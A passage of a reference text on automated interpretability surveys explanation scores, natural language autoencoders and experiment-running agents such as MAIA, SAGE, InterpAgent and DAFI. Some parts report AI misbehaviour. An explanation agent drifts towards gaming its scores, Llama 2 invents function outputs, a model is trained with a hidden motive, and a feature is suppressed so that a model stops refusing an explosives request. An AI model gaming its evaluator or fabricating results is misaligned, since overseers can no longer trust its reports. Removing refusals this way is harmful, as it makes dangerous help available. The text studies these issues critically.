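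Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 explanations fitted the text. Fuzzing agreed best with the human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation (0.60), detection (0.59), surprisal (0.34) and embedding (0.32). Scores that need less compute can therefore replace simulation, though not all equally well. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score, because an explanation that names the right token but the wrong context can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection.

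The new scores also showed a problem with the usual practice of basing explanations only on the strongest activations. These explanations were concise and did well on similar passages, but they missed many of the weaker activations, a failure that can't be detected by scoring only on the top passages. Explanations based on the whole range of activations covered more but were sometimes too vague.

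Another score, generation, reverses the task by having a language model write new sentences that should activate the feature if the explanation is right. The researchers then count how many do. An earlier method called SASC, which Atkinson and Feucht describe, similarly compares activations on text written to fit an explanation with activations on unrelated text. SASC recovered 88% of the correct descriptions in tests on artificial functions with known meanings. On real features, EleutherAI found that a significant fraction of explanations produced no activating sentences. Either the explanations omitted something essential about the context, or the model was bad at writing sentences to match them.

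### What activates a unit and what the unit does

Except for the ablation and intervention scores, these measures concern the inputs that activate a unit. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might help the model capitalize the next word or count sentences. The explanation "activates on full stops" would get an excellent simulation score in either case.

Like the feature for words about reputation, some units are much easier to describe by their output. EleutherAI found one that activates on prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation with nothing obvious in common, but the logit lens showed that it promotes "her", "she" and "herself". Paulo and colleagues found a similar but weak pattern across many features, with lower fuzzing scores tending to go with higher intervention scores. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) had already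 tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons by intervention and found that the neurons had little causal influence on the concepts named in the explanations.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, argue that a description should cover both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the model's output. In one of their examples, a feature activates mainly on sentences about business and competition, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Neither fact alone describes the feature well, but together they suggest that it represents war as a metaphor, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war".

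They compared three sources of evidence. The first was the usual set of top-activating passages. The second was the list of words the feature promotes or suppresses according to the logit lens. For the third, they turned the feature up on 32 random texts and listed the tokens whose scores changed most. A language model wrote a description from each source, and they then ran two tests on each description.

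In the input test, another model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the description, and five neutral ones. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average, by any margin, a criterion the researchers admit may oversimplify. In the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the subject model continued open-ended phrases such as "I think", then repeated this with two other features chosen at random. A judge model read the description and the three sets of texts and had to pick the set produced by amplifying the described feature, which it could do a third of the time by guessing.

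The researchers ran these tests on thousands of features and neurons from four language models. Among descriptions based on one kind of evidence, those using activating passages generally scored highest on the input test, and those using output words scored highest on the output test, with gaps of up to 15–30% in each direction. Descriptions that combined all three kinds of evidence did better than any single kind on both tests, except that Transluce's explanations scored highest on the input test. This is unsurprising because Transluce had selected them for predicting activations.

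Gur-Arieh and colleagues then read the descriptions of 100 features that had passed both tests. The input and output descriptions were much the same for 41% of the features. They covered different aspects that made sense together for 23%, and the output description was a more general version of the input one for another 23%. The two had no clear relation for the remaining 13%. So for more than half of these features, a description from one side alone would have left something out, even though it had passed its test.

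Output evidence can also help researchers find inputs that activate a feature but were missing from the original text. Researchers call a feature "dead" if it never activates on their dataset. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts for 1,850 dead features, using the words each one promotes or suppresses. The prompts activated 62% of the features from the model's running internal state and 9% of those from its layers of neurons. Often a single well-chosen word was enough. But output methods describe features in terms of the subject model's vocabulary, so they may work poorly for a feature that tracks something words don't naturally express, such as position in the text.

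### Explaining a whole activation in words

The methods above explain one unit across many texts. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) introduced a method that describes the whole list of activations at one token of one text. Like an SAE, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) compresses activations and rebuilds them, but the compressed form is a few paragraphs of English.

It consists of two modified copies of the subject model. The verbalizer receives the activations in place of a word in its prompt and writes an explanation. The reconstructor receives only that explanation and tries to reproduce the original activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

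FVE = 1 − (mean squared reconstruction error) / (variance of the activations)

An FVE of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 means one no better than always guessing the average. As with Bills's simulator, a second model has to recover the activations from the explanation alone. Here the score also helps train the verbalizer, which writes several explanations of the same activations. Reinforcement learning makes the explanations that lead to better reconstructions more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from each explanation paired with the true activations.

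This objective doesn't require readable English, and in early experiments some runs drifted into garbled text while their reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to imagine what a language model would be attending to at the end of a passage. This gives an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and further training raises it to 0.6–0.8. A penalty for straying too far from the starting point also helps keep the text legible. The explanations keep the layout of Claude's summaries, short paragraphs with topic headings, throughout training. An NLA thus starts with another model's guesses about what is worth mentioning, and the researchers acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

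Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether explanations that gave good reconstructions were also good explanations. To look for hidden codes, they paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. They also set five tests with known answers, and scores rose during training, though sometimes only a little. On one classification test, the score of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

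The researchers edited explanations to test for causal effects. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's explanation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusted related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit".

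NLAs also produce false claims. For example, an explanation of a passage on Korean history may name a source that the passage never mentions. The rate of such errors stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true. Deleting a true claim from an explanation usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims. The researchers could check these claims against the text, but they have no such record for claims about the model's internal reasoning. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it might infer things the activations do not contain.

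Anthropic therefore treats the explanations as a source of hypotheses and looks for independent evidence. In one trial, an automated agent investigated a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The agent identified the motive in 12–15% of attempts when it had an NLA among its tools and no access to the model's training data, compared with less than 3% when it had other interpretability tools but no NLA. NLAs take too much computation to use everywhere, since each one generates about 500 tokens for every token it explains, so the agent or a researcher first has to decide where to use them.

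## How does an agent run its own experiments on another network?

An automated interpretability agent chooses its own evidence, unlike a natural language autoencoder, which explains whatever activations it receives, or a one-shot labeller, which explains passages somebody has picked. The agent usually proposes hypotheses, designs inputs or interventions, runs them, compares the results with the predictions and revises, repeating these steps until it meets a stopping rule. The systems differ in which experiments the model can run, how it judges a hypothesis and when it stops.

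### Functions with known descriptions

It is hard to tell how good an agent is at explaining real neurons, because nobody has the correct explanations to compare against. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by generating more than 2,000 small functions along with their correct descriptions. An agent could call a function on any input but could not see its code. Some functions did arithmetic, some rearranged letters, and some looked up facts such as a country's capital. The ones most like neurons took a word and returned a number from 0 to 1 for how well it fitted a hidden concept.

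For one of these functions the hidden concept was road transport. GPT-4, acting as the agent, ran four rounds of tests:

| Round | Words tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat, dog, fish, tree, car, house | "car" 0.98, the rest near 0 |
| 2 | love, hate, happiness, sadness, bicycle, airplane | "bicycle" 0.41, the rest near 0 |
| 3 | train, bus, boat, walking, running, swimming, lion, television | "bus" 0.98, "train" 0.13, the rest near 0 |
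| 4 | motorcycle, scooter, helicopter, submarine, spaceship | "motorcycle" 0.95, "scooter" 0.54, the rest near 0 |

GPT-4 concluded that the function responds to ground transportation vehicles. This is close but too broad, because a train is also a ground vehicle and "train" had scored only 0.13. The agent had this evidence for the narrower answer but didn't follow it up.

To grade a description, a second language model read it and picked which of three examples matched, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. Schwettmann and colleagues compared an agent that relied on its own experiments with a model that saw only ten fixed examples, and with an agent that started from those examples and then experimented. These are GPT-4's success rates:

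| Type of function | Own experiments | Fixed examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden concept | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Factual relation | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

On hidden concepts, the agent did much worse alone than a model that ran no experiments. It tended to start with everyday words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which get no response from a function that responds only to arachnids or to *The New York Times*. Two of the ten fixed examples given to the other model always came from a list that people had written for that concept, so it had some idea where to look. The agent needed a similar hint because its instrument was narrow, in Franklin's sense.

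Overall, the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It often got the general behaviour right but missed local exceptions, such as a range of numbers on which the function returned noise. Weaker models made more basic mistakes, and Llama 2 often made up a function's output instead of running the function.

### Programs that draw pictures

MAIA uses the same loop on networks that process images, with a much better set of tools. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues built it on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images (*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, 2024). At each step the model writes a short Python program, and the system runs it and returns the neuron's activations, with the most activating region of each image highlighted. The program can fetch the 15 images that most activate the neuron from ImageNet, a large photo collection, or generate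 and edit pictures, such as by adding antelope horns to a horse. To guard against confirmation bias, it can have a second copy of GPT-4V describe the highlighted regions without access to the current hypotheses. It can also log results for later steps.

Rott Shaham and colleagues first tested MAIA on 85 synthetic neurons built from software that finds named objects in pictures. Some neurons responded to one concept, such as stripes. Others responded to either of two, such as trains or instruments, or to one only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. People recruited online chose which of two descriptions better matched a neuron's true label. They preferred MAIA's description to that of MILAN, the earlier system that labels a fixed set of images, 73% of the time, and to a human expert's 53% of the time. They preferred the expert's to MILAN's 83% of the time.

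For real neurons there was no true label to show the judges. The researchers instead had GPT-4 write prompts for new images that should activate the neuron according to each description, along with prompts for neutral ones. Another copy of GPT-4 matched each description with the seven prompts that fitted it best, and the researchers measured the neuron's activation on the resulting images. They did this for 100 neurons from each of three networks. A better description should lead to higher activations:

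| Network | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| DINO | 1.03 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| CLIP | 2.79 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

The experts were eight interpretability researchers who used MAIA's tools to describe a quarter of the neurons. They typically needed seven rounds of experiments per neuron, but one difficult neuron took 39. MAIA's advantage over MILAN came mostly from the later layers. In the early layers of ResNet-152, the two were about equal.

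The researchers also used MAIA's descriptions to make an image classifier rely less on backgrounds. They trained a network to recognise four dog breeds from pictures in which each breed usually appeared against the same background, so the network partly learned the backgrounds. MAIA tested 50 neurons from the last layer and picked 22 that seemed to respond to a breed regardless of background. A classifier that used only those 22 got 83.7% right when the backgrounds changed, compared with 73.1% for the original network.

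Rott Shaham and colleagues report two main kinds of failure. First, the image tools sometimes drew the wrong thing, for instance when MAIA asked the editor to replace a person with a vase, and this could lead MAIA to a wrong conclusion. Using a better image generator, DALL-E 3, improved the results on two of the three networks. The second failure was confirmation bias. In one case, MAIA generated an underwater scene that activated a neuron more than any ImageNet picture had, then stopped experimenting and gave the neuron a label specific to that scene. The instruction to update its hypotheses only when activations are higher than before may have encouraged this. An explorer in Steinle's sense would also have wanted to know which parts of the scene could be removed without reducing the neuron's activation.

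The synthetic neurons are also limited in a way that matters for concept formation, because the software behind them could only detect things by name. Some real neurons respond to a wheel-and-spoke pattern shared by flower petals and bicycle tyres, and the researchers could not build a synthetic version. The test with known answers therefore left out the units that would have required an agent to describe something without a ready name.

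### SAGE and the lock on the door

SAGE, whose loop corrected the "n't" label, studies SAE features and similar units in language models. GPT-5 fills all four of SAGE's roles, which are to explain the feature, design test sentences, analyse the activations and review the outcome. If a result contradicts the prediction, SAGE can keep the explanation and try a different sentence, in case the first one was at fault.

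The instructions require at least one hypothesis about what should *not* activate the feature. This requirement helped with a feature in Gemma-2-2b whose existing label mentioned "multithreading synchronization", the techniques that stop parts of a program from interfering with one another. SAGE confirmed that the feature activates on locks in several programming languages. It then tried the sentence "He turned the lock on the door." and found no activation, so the final explanation excludes ordinary locks.

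Han and colleagues evaluated SAGE on 120 features, ten from each of four layers in three models. They compared its explanations with labels that GPT-5 wrote in a single pass using the method of Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their explanations. Generative accuracy is the share of newly written sentences that activate the feature to at least half the highest level seen in its top ten passages. Predictive accuracy is a simulation score on held-out text. Averaged over the twelve combinations of model and layer, SAGE scored 0.59 on generative accuracy, compared with 0.30 for the single-pass labels. The difference in predictive accuracy was smaller, 0.71 compared with 0.64.

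SAGE's labels are better on both measures, and it makes sense that the gain is larger on generative accuracy. SAGE spends its whole loop writing sentences to activate a feature, and generative accuracy measures success at nearly the same task. Predictive accuracy is measured on text that nobody wrote with the explanation in mind, including text that activates the feature only weakly.

### A technology feature that turned out to be French

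InterpAgent, the system described in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, can also look for features to explain. If a user asks for features related to Spanish, a subagent called FeatureFinder runs groups of prompts in different languages through the model and tests statistically whether each feature activates more on one group than on the others. A language model then screens the candidates and keeps very few of them, such as 18 out of 2,453 for the Romance languages.

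A second subagent, FeatureExplainer, runs the experimental loop. For each hypothesis it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, and measures the activations. It then ranks the competing hypotheses on seven measures and averages the ranks. Four are versions of the detection, fuzzing, surprisal and embedding scores, and a fifth is a language model's overall rating. The other two compare activations on the two sets of prompts. One is the p-value of a t-test and the other is an effect size, Cohen's d:

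d = (mean activation on predicted positives − mean activation on controls) / pooled standard deviation

A d of 0 means the hypothesis did not separate the prompts at all, and a d above 0.8 conventionally counts as large. Since both measures come from the same activations, this comparison effectively counts twice in the ranking. After each round, the agent looks at the weakest measures and revises the hypothesis.

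The system's main example is feature 9004 in layer 0 of Gemma-2-2b, or L0_F9004. The one-shot label described expressions of knowledge and understanding, particularly about technology and troubleshooting. It fitted the subject of the top passages but left out that they were in informal French. The agent noticed this in its first revision and kept it in the next three:

| Label, abridged | Detection | Effect size d | Average rank |
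|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot: knowledge and understanding, about technology and troubleshooting | 0.89 | 0.00 | 4.07 |
| Revision 1: colloquial French about technology and troubleshooting | 1.00 | 2.24 | 2.28 |
| Revision 2: informal French about technology, troubleshooting and online communication | 1.00 | 2.53 | 1.92 |
| Revision 3: informal French phrases about technology and troubleshooting | 1.00 | −0.72 | 3.50 |
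| Revision 4: informal French about technology | 1.00 | 1.39 | 3.21 |

The experiment clearly led to a better label. Prompts written from the one-shot label activated the feature no more than the controls did, while prompts written from the first revision activated it much more. The detection score alone would have given little sign of the problem, because the wrong label still scored 0.89.

The later revisions are harder to interpret. The second and third have almost the same meaning, yet one has an effect size of 2.53 and the other −0.72. The negative value means that the controls activated the feature more than the predicted positives did. The two results probably differ because each revision was tested on its own small batch of prompts, and some batches were poor tests. The second revision also ranks first only because of its fuzzing score, which was 0.75 when every other label got 0.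 Without this score, the first two revisions would be about level. InterpAgent's version of fuzzing highlights one or two tokens at random and counts how often a language model agrees that they caused the activation. This is a strange way to score a label, because it rewards agreement about randomly chosen tokens.

The loop also left the role of technology unresolved. Every revision keeps technology as the subject, and none of the ranked hypotheses is simply "informal French". A few French sentences about cooking would have helped to show whether technology is necessary for the response, only modifies it, or just happened to be the topic of the top passages.

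In a second example, feature 12773 in layer 4, the labels "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research and methodologies" both did well, so the agent flagged the feature as polysemantic and reported both. The first label came from FeatureFinder and the second was the one-shot label. Every label produced by refinement ranked below both.

InterpAgent can also intervene on the model it studies. At a user's request, it looked for features related to explosives, found a direction, and suppressed it in a version of the model trained to follow instructions. The model then stopped refusing a dangerous request about explosives, but it still refused an unrelated illegal request and answered a harmless one normally. This suggests that the direction contributes to that particular refusal, though the published example covers only a few prompts.

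Explaining a feature this way with GPT-4o-mini took 13 calls to the language model and about three minutes. It cost $0.0061, 34 times as much as a one-shot label. At that rate, explaining the 34 million features of the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would cost about $207,000, compared with the $6,800 estimated earlier for one-shot labels.

### Does refinement beat the first label?

InterpAgent's main result is that refined hypotheses usually rank above the one-shot label. Three language models refined labels for up to four rounds, and the researchers then ranked all the candidates together. A refined hypothesis came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o-mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* presents this as consistent improvement over the one-shot baseline.

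But the one-shot label is compared with four refined ones. If all five were equally good, a refined label would come first 80% of the time by chance. (The 80% is this reference's own calculation, and the paper gives no chance level.) The rates for Gemini and Claude are almost exactly at that level, and the rate for GPT-4o-mini is well below it.

The paper's appendix breaks the wins down by round, which allows a closer check:

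| Model and layer | Features | One-shot | Rev. 1 | Rev. 2 | Rev. 3 | Rev. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, 17 | 60 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 17 | 200 | 20.5% | 24.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 13 | 100 | 21.0% | 27.0% | 18.0% | 21.0% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, 17 | 100 | 34.0% | 6.0% | 18.0% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, 13 | 1,500 | 39.1% | 9.1% | 17.6% | 16.2% | 18.1% |

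For Claude and Gemini, every entry is near 20%. Claude's row rises from left to right, as it should if each round helps, but the whole rise amounts to four of the 60 features. Random variation could easily produce the differences in all three rows. With GPT-4o-mini, the one-shot label won about twice as often as expected by chance, and in the larger sample that gap is far too large for chance to explain. That model's first revision usually made the label worse.

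The table does not support the headline claim, but it does not prove that refinement is useless either. Some runs may have ended before the fourth round, which would leave fewer refined candidates and put the chance level below 80%. The ranking is also noisy, as the French feature showed, and noise pushes every candidate towards an equal share. A fairer test would use new prompts and compare the one-shot label with only the agent's final choice, which would make the chance level 50%. The French feature shows that refinement can correct a label, but nobody will know how often it does until someone runs such a test.

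### Testing both ends of a feature

SAGE tests only what activates a feature, and InterpAgent makes interventions optional. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) introduced DAFI, which makes interventions part of every explanation. DAFI produces three hypotheses for each feature: what activates it, what it promotes in the output, and how the two are connected. For example, a feature might respond to "cat" and "kitten" and promote "cute" and "lovely". The third hypothesis would then be that mentions of cats push the model towards affectionate language.

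DAFI scores each hypothesis separately. For the input hypothesis, a language model writes prompts that should activate the feature and closely related prompts that should not. If A is the share of the first kind that activate it and B the share of the second kind that don't, the input score is

S = 2AB / (A + B)

A hypothesis that is right about every positive prompt but only half the near misses scores 0.67. Both A and B must reach 0.8 to pass.

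For the output hypothesis, DAFI amplifies the feature in a text that already activates it and records which tokens become more or less likely. The score is the share of the total increase that the hypothesis covers, minus a penalty for any suppressed tokens it covers. The first version had no such penalty, so a vague hypothesis could score well by covering every promoted token. The pass mark is 0.5. A language model rates the third hypothesis, the connection, from 1 to 5, and 4 is a pass.

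The agent also uses the scores to decide what to repair. If positive prompts fail to activate the feature, the agent narrows the input hypothesis. If near misses activate it, the agent adds exclusions and writes harder near misses. If the output score is low, the agent collects more tokens, changes the prompts or rewords the hypothesis. It makes the smallest change that addresses the failure, reruns only the affected steps, and keeps the best complete set of hypotheses so far. It saves successful repairs as reusable "skills". After DAFI had practised on 120 features, the share of 50 other features that passed all three tests rose from 58% to 92%.

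DAFI's most interesting tool for exploration is token probing. The agent puts each of the model's roughly 256,000 tokens into a short template and records the feature's activations, instead of searching a corpus for passages that activate the feature. The simplest template is a start-of-text marker followed by the token. Token probing is a wide instrument in Franklin's sense, and it largely avoids the narrow search that held back the agents in FIND. For one feature, the 45 passages available on Neuronpedia mostly highlighted the English word "the". The scan found 22 activating tokens absent from those passages, including "inthe", "Nella" and "Nei", and led the agent to Italian words for "in the".

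Another feature did not activate on any token in the first scan. The agent then put "Despite" before each token in a random sample of 50,000 and found four that activated the feature. It ran a full scan with "Despite" and found 39, including "soundness", "flawless" and "reassurance". The feature apparently responds to something good in a context that is about to qualify it. Like Steinle's explorers, the agent changed a condition that the first experiment had held fixed and found that the effect depended on it.

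On 250 features from Gemma-2-2b, the share that passed all three tests rose from 8% before refinement to 80% after it. Liu and colleagues also compared DAFI with other methods:

| Method | Features | Input score | Output score | Tokens per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 100 | 78.3% | – | 0.80 million |
| Token Change | 100 | – | 27.8% | 0.005 million |
| Claude Code, no budget limit | 25 | 94.0% | 54.8% | 13.3 million |
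| DAFI | 100 | 91.4% | 66.7% | 0.76 million |

Token Change, a method from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, describes a feature by the tokens it affects when amplified. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, received the same pipeline and pass marks as DAFI but no advice on repairs. It did slightly better than DAFI on inputs and worse on outputs, at about 18 times the cost. A general agent can therefore do much of this work without a specialised design if it has the tools and a large enough budget.

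The comparisons give DAFI an advantage because it receives these scores after every round and revises its hypotheses to raise them, whereas SAGE and Token Change were not designed around them. DAFI also keeps its best round and reports that round's scores, so some of the rise from 8% to 80% may come from lucky test prompts. The result also depends on the pass mark, since only 16.4% of features pass after refinement if the connection has to score 5 instead of 4. But it does not seem to depend on one lenient judge. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with 87% of the pass decisions on outputs and 80% of those on connections. Two of the researchers rated 40 features without seeing the scores and agreed with more than 92% of the decisions on connections.

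DAFI also supports Gur-Arieh and colleagues' finding that a feature's inputs and outputs often differ. Among 215 features whose input and output hypotheses both passed, only 29% had the same meaning for input and output. For 64%, the meanings were different but related, as with a feature that responds to tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. The remaining 7% had no apparent connection, as with a feature that responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst". These proportions are approximate, since the two human raters agreed on how the meanings were related for only 70% of the features they checked.

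### When to stop

Agents can always run another experiment, so the stopping rule determines how much they explore.

| System | Stops when | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| MAIA | The model thinks it has proved or disproved every hypothesis | None in its instructions |
| SAGE | It has accepted or rejected every candidate and a final review finds no gaps | A maximum number of turns, then three reviews |
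| InterpAgent | The top label stays the same, its average rank barely improves, and new controls reveal no new counterexamples | A fixed number of rounds, such as four |
| DAFI | All three hypotheses pass, or further repairs make no progress | Ten rounds |

MAIA relies on the model's own confidence to decide when to stop, which can end an investigation too early, as the underwater scene shows. The later systems use measurements instead. InterpAgent's rule is the strictest of the four in principle, because only it explicitly requires a fresh search for counterexamples before the agent stops, but in practice the agent may reach its round limit first.

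Numerical rules can also push an agent towards a particular kind of answer. DAFI's judge gives the lowest rating when the input and output have no supported connection. A feature like the one that pairs the input "progress" with the output "whilst" therefore cannot pass, even if "no connection" is the correct description. The agent will keep looking for a connection until it stops making progress or runs out of rounds.

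InterpAgent can stop even earlier, before it proposes a hypothesis. A language model first checks whether the feature relates to any of the topics under study. If it doesn't, the agent has instructions to abandon the feature, and a user can choose to have it deleted from the results as well. This saves money when someone only wants features for Spanish, but it also means the agent never experiments on a feature that fits none of its starting categories.

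## What do the scores measure?

Agents such as InterpAgent and DAFI keep the highest-scoring explanation, so any fault in the scores affects what the agents find. Researchers have doubted the scores almost from the start. In 2023, a few months after OpenAI published GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2's neurons, a group based mainly at Stanford tested a random sample of 300 from the best explanations, the roughly 1,700 with a simulation score of at least 0.8.

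*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* treats each explanation as a claim that the neuron activates on everything the explanation names and on nothing else. The researchers had a language model write sentences containing things that fitted the explanation, and searched a large corpus for other text that activated the neuron. The neurons activated on 64% of the things their explanations named, and the explanations covered only 50% of the things the neurons activated on. One neuron, explained as "days of the week", activated on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also activated in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

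As in the "bus stop" example, explanations with such errors can still score highly because random test text rarely exposes the errors. The group imagines a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is explained as "the years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5% chance that at least one of the five random excerpts in OpenAI's test contains it, so the faulty explanation will almost always get a perfect score.

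The group also used activation patching to test whether the neurons affected the concepts in their explanations. For example, they ran "The year after 2023 is" with some neurons set to the values they had taken for "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001. The researchers chose neurons by GPT-4's explanations and their scores, at random, or by how closely each neuron's activations tracked the relevant words. On most tasks, the neurons chosen by explanation had about as much effect as the random ones. Those chosen by tracking had far more effect, so the explanations had missed neurons that mattered. Even that effect took hundreds of neurons, and the group found no task on which a single neuron changed the answer.

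The test sample for most scores still consists of activating passages and random others, and later work has found similar problems with features.

### Experts against one-shot labels

In the autumn 2025 cohort of SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI alignment research, Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent to fix the faults of one-shot labels. They studied a dictionary of about 16,000 features on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and began by reading the Delphi pipeline's labels for the first 50. They judged 19 of these labels (38%) to be faulty. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the inputs of features that were better described by their outputs, two were false, and three were hard to read, including one that used 89 words to list markers of days and times.

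The agent had a tool for each kind of fault. It could fetch weakly activating passages as well as strongly activating ones, write sentences designed to disprove its current hypothesis, look up the words a feature promotes, steer the model, and score its drafts. It did correct some labels. Delphi had described one feature as responding to the preposition "on", but the agent found that it responds to nouns related to television.

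Parkhamchuk and Payne then compared Delphi's labels for 27 features with the agent's labels and with explanations by experienced interpretability researchers. The researchers tested prompts and steered the model on Neuronpedia. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, wrote all the machine explanations and did the scoring.

| Source of explanation | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features won |
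|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi (one-shot) | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

(The study's own summary gives 58% for the experts beside the averages for the other two, but 58% is the experts' detection score alone.)

The experts wrote their explanations to meet five criteria: cover most of the activations, be brief, allow for edge cases, have clear boundaries, and mention any effect on the output. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the experts' explanations the best of the three by those criteria. These explanations scored about the same as the others on the embedding score, which only compares an explanation's meaning with that of the passages. They scored lower on detection and fuzzing, where a language model has to apply the explanation as a rule.

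### Why "so far" beat a better description

Feature 1 is the clearest case. Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The expert wrote that the feature activates on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". This explanation scored 59%, not much better than guessing.

Leaving out "thus far" and "to date" barely lowered the score of Delphi's label. If half of the test passages activate the feature, a label that misses only one activating passage in twenty still scores 97.5%. Rare uses of a feature therefore hardly affect the score, although a researcher may need them to work out what the feature represents. In this case, "so far", "thus far" and "to date" together suggest that the feature tracks the idea of time up to the present, rather than one particular phrase.

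The expert explanation's low score is harder to explain. The explanation includes everything in Delphi's label, so a careful reader would identify the same "so far" passages with either one. The additions could lower the score only on passages that contain "thus far" or "to date" but do not activate the feature, and such passages are rare in ordinary text. Almost all of the 38-point drop must therefore come from how Claude Haiku 4.5 applied the longer description. Parkhamchuk and Payne also think the qualifications confused the scoring model. Rescoring the explanation with one clause added at a time would show which clauses lowered the score.

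The experts often qualified their explanations because they looked at weak activations. The passages that activate a feature most strongly usually show a clear pattern, but the lower range, which holds more than 98% of all activations, is much noisier. An explanation that covers it needs conditions and exceptions. One expert described feature 7 as responding to grammatical words used in nonstandard ways. This description held up when Parkhamchuk and Payne tested it by hand, but it scored 30.5% on detection, well below chance.

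They suggest that all three methods may be close to a ceiling because many features have no clean one-sentence description. The best score any method reached fell from 91.6% for features with at least half of their activation on a single token to 76.7% for the most spread-out features, which they call weak evidence for a ceiling. The experts' low scores add little support, since a scoring model that handles conditions badly would produce the same pattern. Delphi and the agent had not reached a ceiling, since a simple script that tried several styles of explanation for each feature and kept the highest-scoring one beat them both.

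### How the agent came to write like Delphi

About 15% of the features in the study are easier to describe by their output than by their inputs. The agent could have found this out with its steering tool, but it rarely used the tool. A true statement about a feature's output does not help a scoring model pick out the passages that activate the feature. The expert wrote that feature 11 anticipates a next word related to applications, and this description scored 55% on detection. Delphi's description of the feature's inputs scored 85.5%. The agent could see its score after each draft, and steering seldom raised it.

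Rewording sometimes raised the score. On feature 7, the agent tested four theories in five rounds of experiments. It then rephrased its explanation 45 times in pursuit of a 2% improvement, without running any more experiments. Chance could produce a gain of that size. If the rephrasings' scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of 45 would beat the average by about 2.2 points even if all of them were equally good. In several other runs, the agent reached a correct explanation partway through and then refined it into a worse one.

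The pressure also came from the people who designed the agent. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised its instructions from version to version, its explanations became more like Delphi's, because the scoring model gave that style higher scores. They write that every approach they tried drifted towards gaming the scores. They also cite the 0.81 correlation between the agent's scores and Delphi's as a sign that the two had converged. This is weaker evidence, because some features are easier to explain and any two competent methods will score well on those.

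The study covers only 27 features, all from one layer and one dictionary. With so few, the two-point difference between Delphi and the agent is meaningless, though the experts' deficit is too large to dismiss. The people who judged the experts' explanations to be better had also chosen the criteria. Most importantly, a single small model did the scoring. A stronger one might apply qualified explanations correctly, in which case much of the experts' deficit would disappear.

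Paulo and colleagues, by contrast, found that fuzzing and detection scores agreed fairly well with people's ratings. The two findings are compatible if the scores rank explanations of a similar style sensibly but misjudge the difference between styles. SAGE clearly beat one-shot labels, but mostly on generative accuracy. The measured benefit of experiments therefore depends a good deal on which score is used.

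### Features of networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether features score badly when they come from a network with random weights, which has learned nothing from training data. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced a trained model's weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, trained SAEs on the activations, and had Llama 3.1 70B explain and score 100 features from each SAE.

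In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model a new random vector for every token, so that a word had a different vector each time it appeared, and the scores fell to about chance. In the smallest models, the trained networks scored noticeably higher than the randomised ones, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in a one-layer model.

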